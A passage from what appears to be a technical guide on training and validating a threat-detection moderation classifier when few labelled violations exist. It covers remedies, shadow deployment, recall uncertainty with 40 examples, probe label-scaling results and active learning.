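Adding the policy text helps most if the company expects to change its policies often, but only if the classifier is trained to use the text, for example with PolicyShiftGuard's pair loss. A specialist is simpler if the threats policy is stable and the company can afford to run another model. The company can still train the specialist on violence data if that source passed the test.

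After choosing a remedy, the company should repeat the final comparison, including its old harassment tests if the new classifier will replace the old one. It can then run the classifier on live traffic for a few days without acting on its flags. Nearly all the flags will be false positives, so the share of messages flagged should be close to the chosen false positive rate of 1%. If the share is 2%, the threshold doesn't fit current traffic.

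### With only a few dozen violations

Suppose the company has found only 40 threats. If a classifier catches 32 of them, its recall is 80%, but the exact 95% interval runs from about 64% to 91%. The paired test doesn't help much either. Even if the pooled classifier catches no new threats, it has to miss six that the unpooled one caught before p falls below 0.05. That is a drop of 15 points in recall, so the company could easily deploy a classifier that had lost 10 points without noticing.

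Training on so few threats may also be of little use if the boundary is subtle. Wu and Wei measured how the error of probes falls as the number of labels grows, using datasets of matched pairs. On one task, telling true statements from false ones that differ only in the answer, their fitted formula for a more complex probe gives

1 − AUC = F + (0.5 − F) × 3,400 / (3,400 + D√N)

D is the number of labels, N is the size of the language model in billions of parameters, and F is the error that remains with unlimited labels. For a model with 72 billion parameters, F is about 0.06. With 64 labels the formula gives an AUC of 0.56, barely better than chance, and with 1,000 labels it gives 0.82. Smaller models need more labels, and Wu and Wei estimate that getting halfway from chance to F takes about 240 labels at 72 billion parameters and 8,200 at half a billion. Simpler probes that read only the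 last token did better when labels were scarce. These figures won't carry over exactly to threats, but based on them, 40 examples are unlikely to teach a fine distinction from scratch.

Sadhu and colleagues got much better results from ten labelled pairs, with an average AUC of 0.952 on regulatory cases. But they used additional labelled cases to choose a layer and a threshold, and a word-count classifier scored 0.896 on the same benchmark. A few examples may be enough only when violations use words that permitted messages rarely use.

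With only 40 threats, the company would probably do best to keep them all for testing. It could start with a general model or guard given the threats policy, or train on borrowed messages that annotators have relabelled under that policy. It can still set the threshold and check the false-positive rate, since neither requires threats. Writing matched pairs of threatening and non-threatening messages would give it a larger test of the boundary between them, although invented threats may be easier or harder to detect than real ones.

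The classifier can then help find more threats through active learning. Until the company has collected 100 or 200 threats, it can't reliably measure a moderate loss from pooling. In the meantime, it could use flags only to send messages to reviewers, and borrow only items whose labels its annotators have checked.
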